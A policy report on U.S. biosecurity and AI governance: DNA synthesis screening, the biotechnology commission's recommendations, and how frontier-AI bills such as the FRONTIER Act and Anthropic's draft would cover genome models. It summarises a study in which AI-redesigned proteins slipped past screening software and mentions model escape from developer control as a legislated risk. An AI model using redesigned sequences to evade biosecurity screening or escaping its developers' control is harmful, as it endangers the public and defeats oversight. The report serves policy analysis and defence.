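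The main published test of whether screening catches AI-altered proteins is *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, published in *Science* in October 2025. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, chose 72 proteins of concern, used openly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions on a computer, and ran the sequences through four screening programs.

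The programs recognized the altered proteins less reliably than the natural ones. Results varied a lot, and the weakest program missed most of the altered versions. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's developers on updates. The updated programs caught on average about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work like the original protein. This figure excludes versions the AI had changed so much that they probably wouldn't work, which the programs caught less often.

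The team didn't make any of the proteins, so "most likely to work" is a computer prediction. Some of the 3% that got through may be harmless, and some of the versions that looked broken might work. The test covered single proteins, not whole viruses. Because it examined software rather than companies, it can't show how often a supplier's staff would have stopped a suspicious customer whose order the software had passed, or how many suppliers have installed the updates.

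Encouragingly, the developers were able to fix much of the problem quickly once they knew about it. But they found out only because someone tested for it, and the design tools have improved since. NIST's red-teaming could make such tests routine. NTI wants Congress to authorize NIST to test screeners specifically against AI-designed sequences.

### The June 2026 open letter

On June 3, 2026, a group of researchers, technologists, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter (text in GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026) asking Congress to make screening mandatory for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as for the machines that make them. The signatories also wanted suppliers to keep records.

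The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter supporting mandatory screening and recordkeeping for nucleic acid synthesis, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI helped organize the letter. Nobel laureates and leaders of American companies that manufacture synthetic DNA also signed.

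The AI executives were asking for a law that would mainly bind another industry and cost their own companies very little, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would accept for themselves. The DNA companies' signatures count for more because these companies would have to follow the rules. They also have a commercial reason to want a law, since it would impose the same costs on competitors that don't screen. Hopkins lists industry support among the main sources of political momentum for screening, but it also lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules, among the risks.

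### The bills in Congress

Three bills deal directly with synthesis screening. Two are meant to close the gap that the funding-based policy leaves, and the third would support voluntary standards.

| Bill | Introduced | Whom it would bind | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 | January 29, 2026 | Companies that sell synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to buyers in the United States | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
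| H.R. 10197 | August 31, 2026 | Suppliers in the synthesis market | Referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
| H.R. 3029 | April 28, 2025 | NIST only | Passed the House on July 20, 2026; referred to the Senate Commerce Committee the next day |

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding regulations for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and for makers and resellers of synthesis machines. The rules would apply regardless of whether the buyer had federal funding or the seller was American.

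The bill would require suppliers to screen orders against an official list of sequences of concern and verify their customers. Commerce would audit suppliers and randomly test them with deceptive orders. After a grace period to fix the problem, it could revoke the approved status of suppliers that kept failing. The bill also provides for a shared system to detect split orders while protecting customers' privacy, which the November policy seems to lack.

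The bill would move the penalties from the buyer to the seller. The attorney general could sue a supplier that broke the rules, and a court could order the supplier to stop or make it pay up to $750,000 ($500,000 for an individual). A large company could probably afford that, so it might worry more about a court order against further violations.

To limit the burden on research, Commerce would have to exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and let suppliers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record. It would also have to update the regulations at least every two years, whereas the November policy calls for a review every four. Senator Cotton's office lists the synthesis companies Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's supporters.

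S. 3741 places no duty on model developers either. The bill treats biological AI mainly as a tool for the government. NIST would research and build prototypes of "sequence-to-function models", which predict what a stretch of DNA does and might recognize a dangerous sequence that doesn't look like anything on the list. NIST would also set up a "sandbox", a secure environment for testing biosecurity tools and possible forms of oversight. Model developers might take part, but the bill wouldn't require them to.

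The House bill, H.R. 10197, is meant to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The Senate bill defines a supplier by its sales to people in the United States, so it would not cover an American company's sales abroad. NTI wants the final law to cover those sales too. It sees strengths in both bills and has asked their sponsors and the committee leaders to merge them.

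A federal screening law will almost certainly have to wait for the next Congress. Neither bill appears to have left committee by early December 2026, and any bill that hasn't passed both chambers expires when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress. States could act sooner, and The Scientist's article describes a California proposal, Assembly Bill 1864, that would set similar requirements there.

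H.R. 3029 has advanced furthest, probably because it requires the least. It would direct NIST to do measurement research, lead the development of standards and bring companies, universities and nonprofits together to agree on good practice. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes this as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". The House passed the bill under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, 2026).

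The bill could still help with the November policy's weakest point. The version that reached the House floor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3029* (2026), authorizes $5 million a year for this work from 2027 to 2031. But the money would come out of funds already authorized for NIST's laboratories, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. NIST could therefore get another screening assignment with no additional money for it.

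## What did the biotechnology commission recommend, and what has Congress taken up?

In April 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) advised Congress to enforce DNA screening, coordinate federal work on biotechnology, and produce more and better biological data for training AI models. It did not propose a compute threshold, a license or a definition for risky biological models. Four bills would carry out its main advice on coordination and data, but neither chamber appears to have passed any of them by early December 2026. The bills would place duties on federal agencies and the researchers they fund.

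### A commission on competition with China

Congress created the commission in 2021, through the annual defense act for fiscal 2022, to study what biotechnology means for national security. Four of its 11 members were sitting legislators, two from each party and two from each chamber. The other seven came from industry, universities and past administrations, and included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Senator Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, chaired the commission.

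The commission consulted more than 1,800 people and published its unanimous conclusions in *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (NSCEB, 2025). It warned that China was close to overtaking the United States in biotechnology and that the United States had about three years to respond. Above all, it wanted the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years, mainly to attract more private investment. The commission made 49 recommendations in all, according to the Federation of American Scientists' statement of support, *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025).

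The recommendations are addressed to Congress and are not binding. By law, the commission was to dissolve 18 months after publishing them, around October 2026. It planned to spend that time helping legislators turn them into bills. All four legislators on the commission have since sponsored or co-sponsored at least one such bill.

### The recommendations that touch biological AI

| Number | What the commission wanted | Who would have to act |
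|---|---|---|
| 1.1a | A National Biotechnology Coordination Office | The White House |
| 2.4a | Treatment of biotechnology infrastructure and data as critical infrastructure | Department of Homeland Security |
| 3.3b | Consideration of export controls that keep certain advanced biotechnology items from all buyers in China | Commerce Department, then exporters |
| 4.1a | A "Web of Biological Data", a single place where researchers can find good data | Department of Energy |
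| 4.1b | Standards for biological data that are ready for use in AI models | NIST, then recipients of federal research money |
| 4.1c | A program to sequence the genomes of life on public lands | Department of the Interior |
| 4.1d | A network of "cloud labs", automated laboratories that scientists operate remotely | National Science Foundation |
| 4.2a | Oversight of the rules that keep bulk and sensitive biological data from China, and new ones if needed | Congress |
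| 4.4a | Safe, secure and responsible biotechnology, including enforced gene synthesis screening | Executive branch, then laboratories and DNA suppliers |
| 6.1d | Agreements with other countries to share biological data | State Department |
| 6.2a | International norms and standards for biotechnology | State Department and NIST |

The commission's closest proposal to a threshold is recommendation 4.1b, which would have NIST decide how large a federally funded dataset must be before its creators have to make it ready for AI. This threshold would identify data that the government should help people train models on, whereas the one in Executive Order 14110 identified models that the government should know about.

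The commission proposed a licensing system for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, not for AI models. It also wanted NIST to define "AI-ready" data, a term that describes how useful data are rather than how dangerous a model trained on them might be.

The commission did not say why it left the models alone, but its discussion of export controls suggests a possible reason. It wrote that much of biotechnology's value lies in things these controls can't easily contain, including expertise, biological data and intellectual property. Physical equipment is easier to control. Model weights are more like those less tangible assets, because anyone with a copy can send them abroad in minutes.

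The commission had addressed AI more directly in its January 2024 white paper, *Policy Options for AIxBio*. It suggested that policymakers consider ways to promote innovation while encouraging responsible development and continually assessing future risk. One option was a safe computing environment with biology-specific models and data, which was already closer to a research service than to regulation.

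### Why the commission concentrated on data

The commission's favorite example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades, mostly one at a time. The bank's strict requirements for describing each structure and measuring its quality made the collection unusually good training data.

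Most of biology has nothing comparable. NSCEB's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* describes the genomic collection at the National Institutes of Health as one of the most comprehensive in the world. But the collection is spread over several databases that were not designed to be used together, and even laboratories within one institution organize their data differently. As a result, a researcher might need months to answer a single question.

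The commission also thought China was exploiting an imbalance by collecting public data from other countries while closing off its own. The commission pointed to BioMap, a Chinese-founded company that had announced a life-science model with more than 100 billion parameters, over twice as many as Evo 2.

Better data would help both medicine and misuse, but the commission took a rather narrow view of security. It defined "sensitive biological data" as data that could identify a person or a group of people. This definition covers a patient's genome but not a table showing which mutations help an influenza virus spread, although such a table might be far more dangerous as training data.

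The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) argues in a memo that some biological data is risky to release without safeguards, so the federal government should build a managed-access system that serves both innovation and security. Hopkins wanted something similar after the AI Action Plan. A central system could make dangerous data easier to find, but it would also give the government one place to control access. Much of the data is already public, so these controls would matter most for new experimental results.

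Some of the commission's ideas advanced faster in the White House than in Congress. The administration's AI Action Plan, published three months after the commission's report, includes similar proposals on data standards, public lands and cloud labs, which may have come from the commission.

### A new body for biosecurity

Recommendation 4.4a goes furthest toward binding private parties. NSCEB thought the government relied on two crude tools: moratoriums, which stop research until the rules catch up, and lists of dangerous organisms, which work badly for risks that scientists don't yet understand. It complained that the government had taken 13 years to update its guidance on gene synthesis screening, and that the update still applied only to federal research.

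The commission offered one possible solution, a new body that it would place in the Commerce Department. The body would

- look for emerging risks and gaps in oversight, partly through a channel for whistleblowers;
- fund safety research, such as machine learning that judges how worrying an unfamiliar sequence is;
- encourage laboratories and companies to adopt good practice;
- take over existing biosecurity policies and enforce gene synthesis screening;
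- license laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4, the two highest;
- work with other countries on standards.

This would be a big change. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain pathogens and toxins. The commission also wanted its new body to modernize and oversee that program. A laboratory license would presumably also apply to privately funded facilities, because the commission called for a "comprehensive" system.

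The body's role in AI would be much smaller. It would help other agencies adapt policies where biotechnology overlaps with other technologies. The commission gives the example of cybersecurity for biological algorithms and data. The body could presumably also study biological design tools as an emerging risk. The commission did not suggest that developers register models, test them or ask permission to release them.

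The commission's chart of existing federal biosecurity work lists the "Executive Order on Safe and Secure AI", presumably Order 14110, which was no longer in force. The accompanying text doesn't propose restoring the order's reporting requirement.

No bill seems to create the whole body. S. 3741, one of the synthesis screening bills, would assign its screening work to the Commerce Department. *Deterrence by Resilience*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists two other bills that overlap with the body's duties. Senator Tim Kaine's Engineering Biology Readiness Act (S. 4363) would have agencies analyze the risks of engineering biology and recommend changes to the law. S. 4227, a bill on illegal laboratories, would require regular evaluations of high-containment laboratories and national safety standards. The center's summary does not mention licenses.

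### The four bills

| Bill | Main sponsors | Main duty | Terms it defines | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Biotechnology Initiative Act (S. 1387, H.R. 2756) | Senate: Young, Padilla; House: Bice | The president sets up a coordination office | Biological data, biotechnology | Senate committee hearing, March 19, 2026 |
| Web of Biological Data Act (S. 4770, H.R. 9307) | Senate: Young, Padilla, Kim, Rounds; House: Van Epps, Auchincloss | The Department of Energy has a data platform built | Neither biological data nor AI models | Introduced June 11, 2026 |
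| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (S. 4069, H.R. 7907) | Senate: Young, Luján; House: Khanna, Obernolte | NIST sets data standards | Biological data; leaves "AI-ready" to NIST | Senate bill introduced March 12, 2026 |
| Cloud LAB Act (S. 2676, H.R. 7801) | Senate: Young, Kim; House: Obernolte, Khanna | The National Science Foundation funds automated laboratories | Biological data, cloud laboratory | Senate bill introduced August 1, 2025; House bill March 4, 2026 |

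Every pair has support from both parties.

Three of the Senate bills define biological data in almost the same words, which come from a NIST glossary. The definition covers information "derived from the structure, function, or process of a biological system" that is measured, collected or aggregated for analysis, including descriptions attached to that information.

This definition is much broader than the "biological sequence data" in Executive Order 14110. It includes the protein structures used to train AlphaFold, and it seems to cover X-rays and heart-rate records too. That does little harm in bills about formatting and sharing data, but if Congress used the same definition to decide which AI models to regulate, the rules might cover ordinary medical software along with genome models.

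### Coordination, with a small role for biosecurity

The *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025* is the broadest of the four and follows recommendation 1.1a. It would give the president 180 days to create the coordination office in the White House and appoint its director. Thirteen named departments and agencies would take part. Within two years, they and the office would have to publish a national strategy, including an inventory of all federal databases that hold biological data.

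The bill authorizes $132 million over five years for the office. Much of the office's work would be to promote biotechnology by coordinating research, helping companies bring products to market, and easing regulation of well-understood products.

The bill also calls for biosafety and biosecurity strategies. Agencies would have to create an adaptable framework for new biosecurity problems, one that identifies necessary safeguards for "new products, processes, and systems of biotechnology". The bill defines biotechnology to include indirect uses of living organisms or their parts, so someone could argue that a genome model qualifies. Even if it does, the bill would give the office no power to make a private developer adopt a safeguard. The text mentions AI mainly in connection with biotechnology research or as a tool for using biological data.

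### A central source of data

The *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026*, a bill in Congress, would carry out the commission's recommendation 4.1a. The Department of Energy would hold a competition to choose one of its national laboratories to build a platform for biological data. The platform would host some data and link to existing databases for the rest. A test version covering a few types of data would be due after two years. After five years, the platform would have to be open to American researchers and connected to any database that hosts federally funded data. Hosted data would need to be in a standard format suitable for training AI models.

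The bill authorizes $500 million in all:

- $30 million over the first three years for research on managing biological data;
- $310 million over the same period for the test version;
- $80 million in each of the following two years.

The bill's sponsors present security largely as competition with China. In NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource*, Young speaks of protecting data "from exploitation by the Chinese Communist Party". The laboratory would have to limit access by adversarial countries and by countries that don't share their own data in return.

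The bill has some protection against other kinds of misuse. Access controls would be tiered by how sensitive the data are, and the laboratory would work with federal biosecurity agencies on the safeguards. At least one of the 12 advisory board members would have to be an expert in biosecurity research. But the bill leaves it to the laboratory and its advisers to decide which data are dangerous and whether pathogen data should be in the most restricted tier. Those decisions would affect what people could train with the platform.

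### Standards and automated laboratories

The *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act*, a bill in Congress, comes closest to imposing a duty on researchers. NIST would have two years to define "AI-ready" and set standards for data from "qualified" federally funded research. It would decide which research qualifies based on factors including grant size, dataset size and the researchers' expertise. Funding agencies would then need policies that require qualified recipients to produce AI-ready data and provide enough money to cover the cost.

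The House version, the *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (H.R. 7907), differs slightly. According to its official title, NIST would "facilitate the establishment" of the standards, whereas under the Senate bill NIST would establish them.

The Senate bill has cybersecurity provisions but never mentions biosecurity. It would let NIST decide, after consulting the responsible agency's chief data officer, that a dataset isn't AI-ready even though it meets the definition. The bill gives no criteria for this decision, so NIST could perhaps use it to keep a hazardous dataset out of the program. That wouldn't stop the researchers from publishing the data elsewhere.

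Suppose a university laboratory has a large federal grant to measure how thousands of mutations affect an influenza protein. If the work qualified, the laboratory would have to format its results for easy use in training AI models. The national platform could then link to the results and control access to them. Neither bill would regulate what anyone makes from the results, so a company that got access and trained a model on them would have no duty under either bill to test or report the model.

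The last bill, U.S. Congress' *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act of 2025* (2025), would have the National Science Foundation fund at least five automated laboratories, two in a first round and three later. Scientists would program the laboratories' robots remotely, and the laboratories would collect the new data partly to train AI models. Researchers doing nonproprietary work would pay little or nothing.

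A remote laboratory could also help a malicious user who lacks practical skills. The Belfer Center says the bill requires identity checks on users and standards for logging and auditing experiments, but the Senate text requires much less. The foundation would have to plan for biosecurity from the start of each laboratory's development, and an advisory board would recommend safeguards against misuse, which the text does not specify.

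A rival bill from Senators John Fetterman and Ted Budd, the *National Programmable Cloud Laboratories Network Act of 2025* (2026), is further along. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a version of it and reported it to the full Senate on July 13, 2026.

### What has moved, and the defense acts

None of the four commission bills seems to have got past a committee hearing. The Senate's health committee held a hearing on the coordination bill in March 2026, which BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists as the bill's last action. The Belfer Center's list, which runs to August 2026, shows no committee vote on any of the four. Like the screening bills, they have until early January 2027 to pass.

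Recommendation 4.1c has its own bill, the America's Living Library Act (S. 4023, H.R. 7832), which would have the Interior Department catalog and sequence life on public lands. It hadn't had a committee vote by August either. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* suggests that the American Genetic Privacy Act (H.R. 2286) might partly fulfill recommendation 4.2a, because it would prohibit disclosing certain genetic information to China.

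The annual defense act has been a more reliable way to pass biotechnology measures, since Congress passes it almost every year. The act for fiscal 2025 required the intelligence agencies to write a strategy against foreign adversaries' use of biotechnology. The act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, adopted much of recommendation 2.5b by including a version of the BIOSECURE Act. That version restricts federal agencies and their contractors from using equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", a category aimed at suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. The restriction is binding, but it places no duty on companies for training or releasing biological AI models.

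The fiscal 2026 act contains other biotechnology provisions, mostly for the Defense Department. It is unclear whether the fiscal 2027 defense bill includes any of the four commission bills.

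## How would bills on AI safety in Congress define and regulate models?

The main AI safety bills in Congress would regulate only the largest AI models, and today's biological models are too small to be covered. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a thousand times the threshold Executive Order 14110 set for biological models. Some of the bills name biological weapons as a danger, but their requirements would apply mostly to companies that make large language models. None of the bills appears to have passed either chamber by early December 2026.

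### One genome model under six proposals

Executive Order 14110 would have covered a model trained only on DNA with 2 × 10^24 operations, about as many as Evo 2 took. Training such a model would cost about $2.5 million at the 2024 chip prices that Heim assumed. The newer proposals usually set the threshold at 10^26 operations, 50 times as many as this model would use.

| Proposal | Models covered | Compute threshold | Is the genome model covered? | Main duty | Agency | Status |
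|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024 (S. 5616) | "Covered frontier" models | 10^26 in the sponsors' earlier outline | Not at that threshold | Federal review of safeguards | New office in the Commerce Department | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | "Advanced" AI systems | 10^26 | No | Take part in federal testing | Energy Department | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
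| Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 (S. 3952) | AI systems in general | None known | CAISI could evaluate it | Falls on CAISI | Commerce Department | Not passed |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | Foundation models | None in the 2023 version | Arguable | Disclose information about the model | Federal Trade Commission in the 2023 version | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | General-purpose foundation models | 10^26 | No | Reports and audits, depending on the developer's size | Commerce Department | Introduced July 23, 2026 |
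| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | None reported | Probably not | Independent evaluation | Commerce Department and federal courts | Circulated as a draft |

If the training compute of the largest genome models keeps growing two- to threefold a year, a successor to Evo 2 would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations between late 2028 and late 2030.

A DNA model that exceeded a bill's compute threshold would be covered only if it also met any other conditions in the bill's definition. CongressDocket, a bill tracker, describes S. 2938 as covering any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a DNA model above that threshold would qualify. The FRONTIER Act adds conditions that a DNA model might never meet.

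### What the FRONTIER Act counts as a frontier model

The bill began as part of a much broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released in June. In July, Obernolte introduced a stand-alone bill with five cosponsors, including Trahan, that carries over the draft's proposals for frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

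Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model must first be a "foundation model", which is

- trained on a broad data set;
- "designed for generality of output"; and
- adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks.

It must also have taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

The genome model probably meets the third condition, since biologists can use a single model to judge mutations, find genes and write new DNA. Whether genomes are "broad" data is as debatable as it was under Biden's order. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because the model outputs only DNA and scores. A court could therefore decide that a genome model of any size falls outside the bill.

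The Commerce Department could not extend the bill to models below its compute threshold by regulation. A new under secretary for AI security would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. The bill tells this official to choose a level that captures the models that present catastrophic risk, which is odd when the threshold can't be lowered. If tests showed that a small genome model was dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

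A biological model built from a frontier model could still come under the bill. The compute count includes the original training run as well as fine-tuning and other later training. A company that trained a language model past 10^26 operations and then trained it further on genomes would still have a frontier model, provided the result remained general enough. It is unclear from the bill's wording whether, if a university did the same with a downloaded open-weight frontier model, the original developer's compute would count toward the university's total.

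### Biological risk in the FRONTIER Act

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For example, a model could help someone with a biological weapon in ways that publicly available sources don't.

Under this definition, a small genome model counts only as a tool that a frontier model uses. Suppose a frontier language model operated the genome model for a novice and helped design a pathogen. The definition excludes harm that a frontier model causes together with other software only if the frontier model did not materially contribute, so the language model's developer would have to account for the combination. The genome model's developer would have no duty under the bill.

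Another exclusion covers information that people can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". If a downloadable genome model is not legally a foundation model, a frontier developer might argue that any design the genome model can produce is already public. The sponsors may not have intended this, and they could prevent it by not counting any AI model's outputs as a public source.

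### Duties by size of developer

The duties increase with the developer's income and spending, measured over the previous three years:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report when it released a new or substantially changed frontier model. It would also report critical safety incidents, such as stolen model weights, to Commerce within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, hire an outside auditor every year and register with Commerce.
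- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed independent organization to assess its safeguards, with a report at least every six months.

Most violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

These tiers would limit the bill's effect even on a much larger genome model. Training one with more than 10^26 operations would cost the nonprofit laboratory about $125 million at Heim's prices, far below the $1 billion needed for the middle tier. If Commerce accepted the model as a foundation model, the laboratory would have to publish a report, but the report would include only risk assessments done under the laboratory's own risk plan. Only larger developers need such a plan, so the laboratory could comply without testing the model for biological risk.

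For the largest developers, assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This question is sensible but very hard to answer in biology, where it could mean comparing likely progress on new medicines with a small chance of a pandemic. The bill would have each assessor propose a method, which the under secretary would have to find adequate before granting a license.

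### The case for and against the bill

The sponsors present the narrow coverage as an advantage. Obernolte wants oversight to focus on the largest developers and most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, argues that Congress should not regulate every developer the same way. The narrow coverage would exempt thousands of small biological research tools that pose little danger, but also the few biological models that might deserve attention.

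LawAI, a legal research group, called the June discussion draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI because it would address national security risks openly and with a clear legal basis. But LawAI advised Congress against passing the draft as written and wanted stronger federal powers and less interference with state laws.

Other safety groups set out a higher minimum in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wanted binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet the first two demands, since Commerce would set minimum requirements for risk plans and larger developers would need audits. It conflicts with the third because it would override some state rules for AI developers.

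Some critics think Congress should do less. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues for light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

### Who could stop a dangerous model?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would normally go like this:

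1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. In an emergency, the Secretary can skip this and act first.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as Commerce serves it on the developer. It lasts no more than 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request, and Commerce has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
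4. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making new findings.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could face up to 10 years in prison.

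This would be the only way for the executive branch to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done in June when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. The limit protects only frontier models, so the government would keep whatever powers it has over a smaller genome model, including export controls, but would gain no new ones.

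Anthropic's draft bill would make a model harder to block. The company had been privately showing the draft to legislators when Politico published it on October 16, 2026. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

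That test closely resembles the FRONTIER Act's, but the procedure differs. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the AI policy group, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

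The drafts also differ on evaluators. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would register with Commerce but not need a license. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act would also let developers pay their auditors, but the assessors of the largest developers could lose their licenses for poor work.

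Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" that it had supported publicly since June. After the June withdrawals, the company understandably wants a court involved. Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security, as well as ways to handle containment failures and the automation of AI research, which the FRONTIER Act lacks.

The critics have the better argument on blocking, though, at least for biology. If a developer is about to release a dangerous open-weight model, an order that takes a few weeks in court could come too late. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act first and defend its decision afterward, which seems right for that danger. A closed model is different because its developer can withdraw it later, and a mistaken order would do more damage relative to its benefit.

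The draft would also prevent Commerce from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the planned revision.

Neither procedure would help much with the genome model. It is too small for an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. According to public accounts, Anthropic's draft sets duties for AI companies and their frontier models, so it probably would not cover a nonprofit's DNA model either, even if the danger was a biological weapon.

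### Federal review and federal testing

Two Senate bills would have the government examine models itself. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced one of them, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on December 19, 2024. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. According to the sponsors' summary (Office of Sen. Hassan, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*), developers would have had to meet cybersecurity standards, and the new office would have had 90 days to review a frontier model's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

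Ninety days is three times as long as the voluntary access period in Trump's June 2026 order. The sponsors included a presumption of approval to answer the objection that this would delay harmless products. The developer would not have had to prove that a model was safe, but the office would have needed a reason to stop it.

Four of the senators had outlined the idea in April 2024. They proposed to cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for certain fields, including bioengineering. This definition is more useful for biology than the FRONTIER Act's because it would not require a specialized DNA model to produce general output. But a DNA model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, though the kind of specialized model the senators had in mind, would not have been covered because it fell below the compute threshold.

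In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the Center for AI Policy welcomed the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 as the first bill in Congress to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. The bill had only two weeks to pass before that Congress ended, and AGORA's entry of the same name now lists it as defunct.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for advanced AI systems. Developers that failed to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Under the FRONTIER Act, $1 million is the maximum fine.

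One of the bill's stated purposes is to give Congress test results before it decides how to regulate AI. The Energy Department would send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight every year. Testing first makes sense for biological models, because the lack of good evidence is one of the main obstacles to defining them well. But the program would collect evidence only on systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, which excludes every biological model known to have been trained so far. The Energy Secretary could propose another definition, including one with a lower threshold, but Congress would have to approve it. The FRONTIER Act does not allow its threshold to be lowered.

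*S 2938 Introduced* (2025), a review of the bill on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, argues that mandatory disclosure backed by fines is already regulation in practice and would certainly lead to more regulation. It also notes that the bill provides no new funding, which biological tests would probably need.

The bill has not left the Senate Commerce Committee, but its main idea also appears in a much longer 2026 bill from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, which has one section on an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and another on developers' obligation to participate.

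### Disclosure, CAISI and studies

Some proposals would put less pressure on developers but could cover more kinds of models. The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 (S. 3952) would give CAISI a statutory basis. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a director, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, who would oversee evaluations of AI systems from the United States and its competitors.

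Under that description, CAISI could evaluate the genome model because nothing limits the work to models trained with a certain amount of compute. A statute would also make it harder for a future administration to close the center. But CAISI can already test an open-weight genome model, so the bill would change little for biology unless Congress also gave the center money or told it to look at biological design tools.

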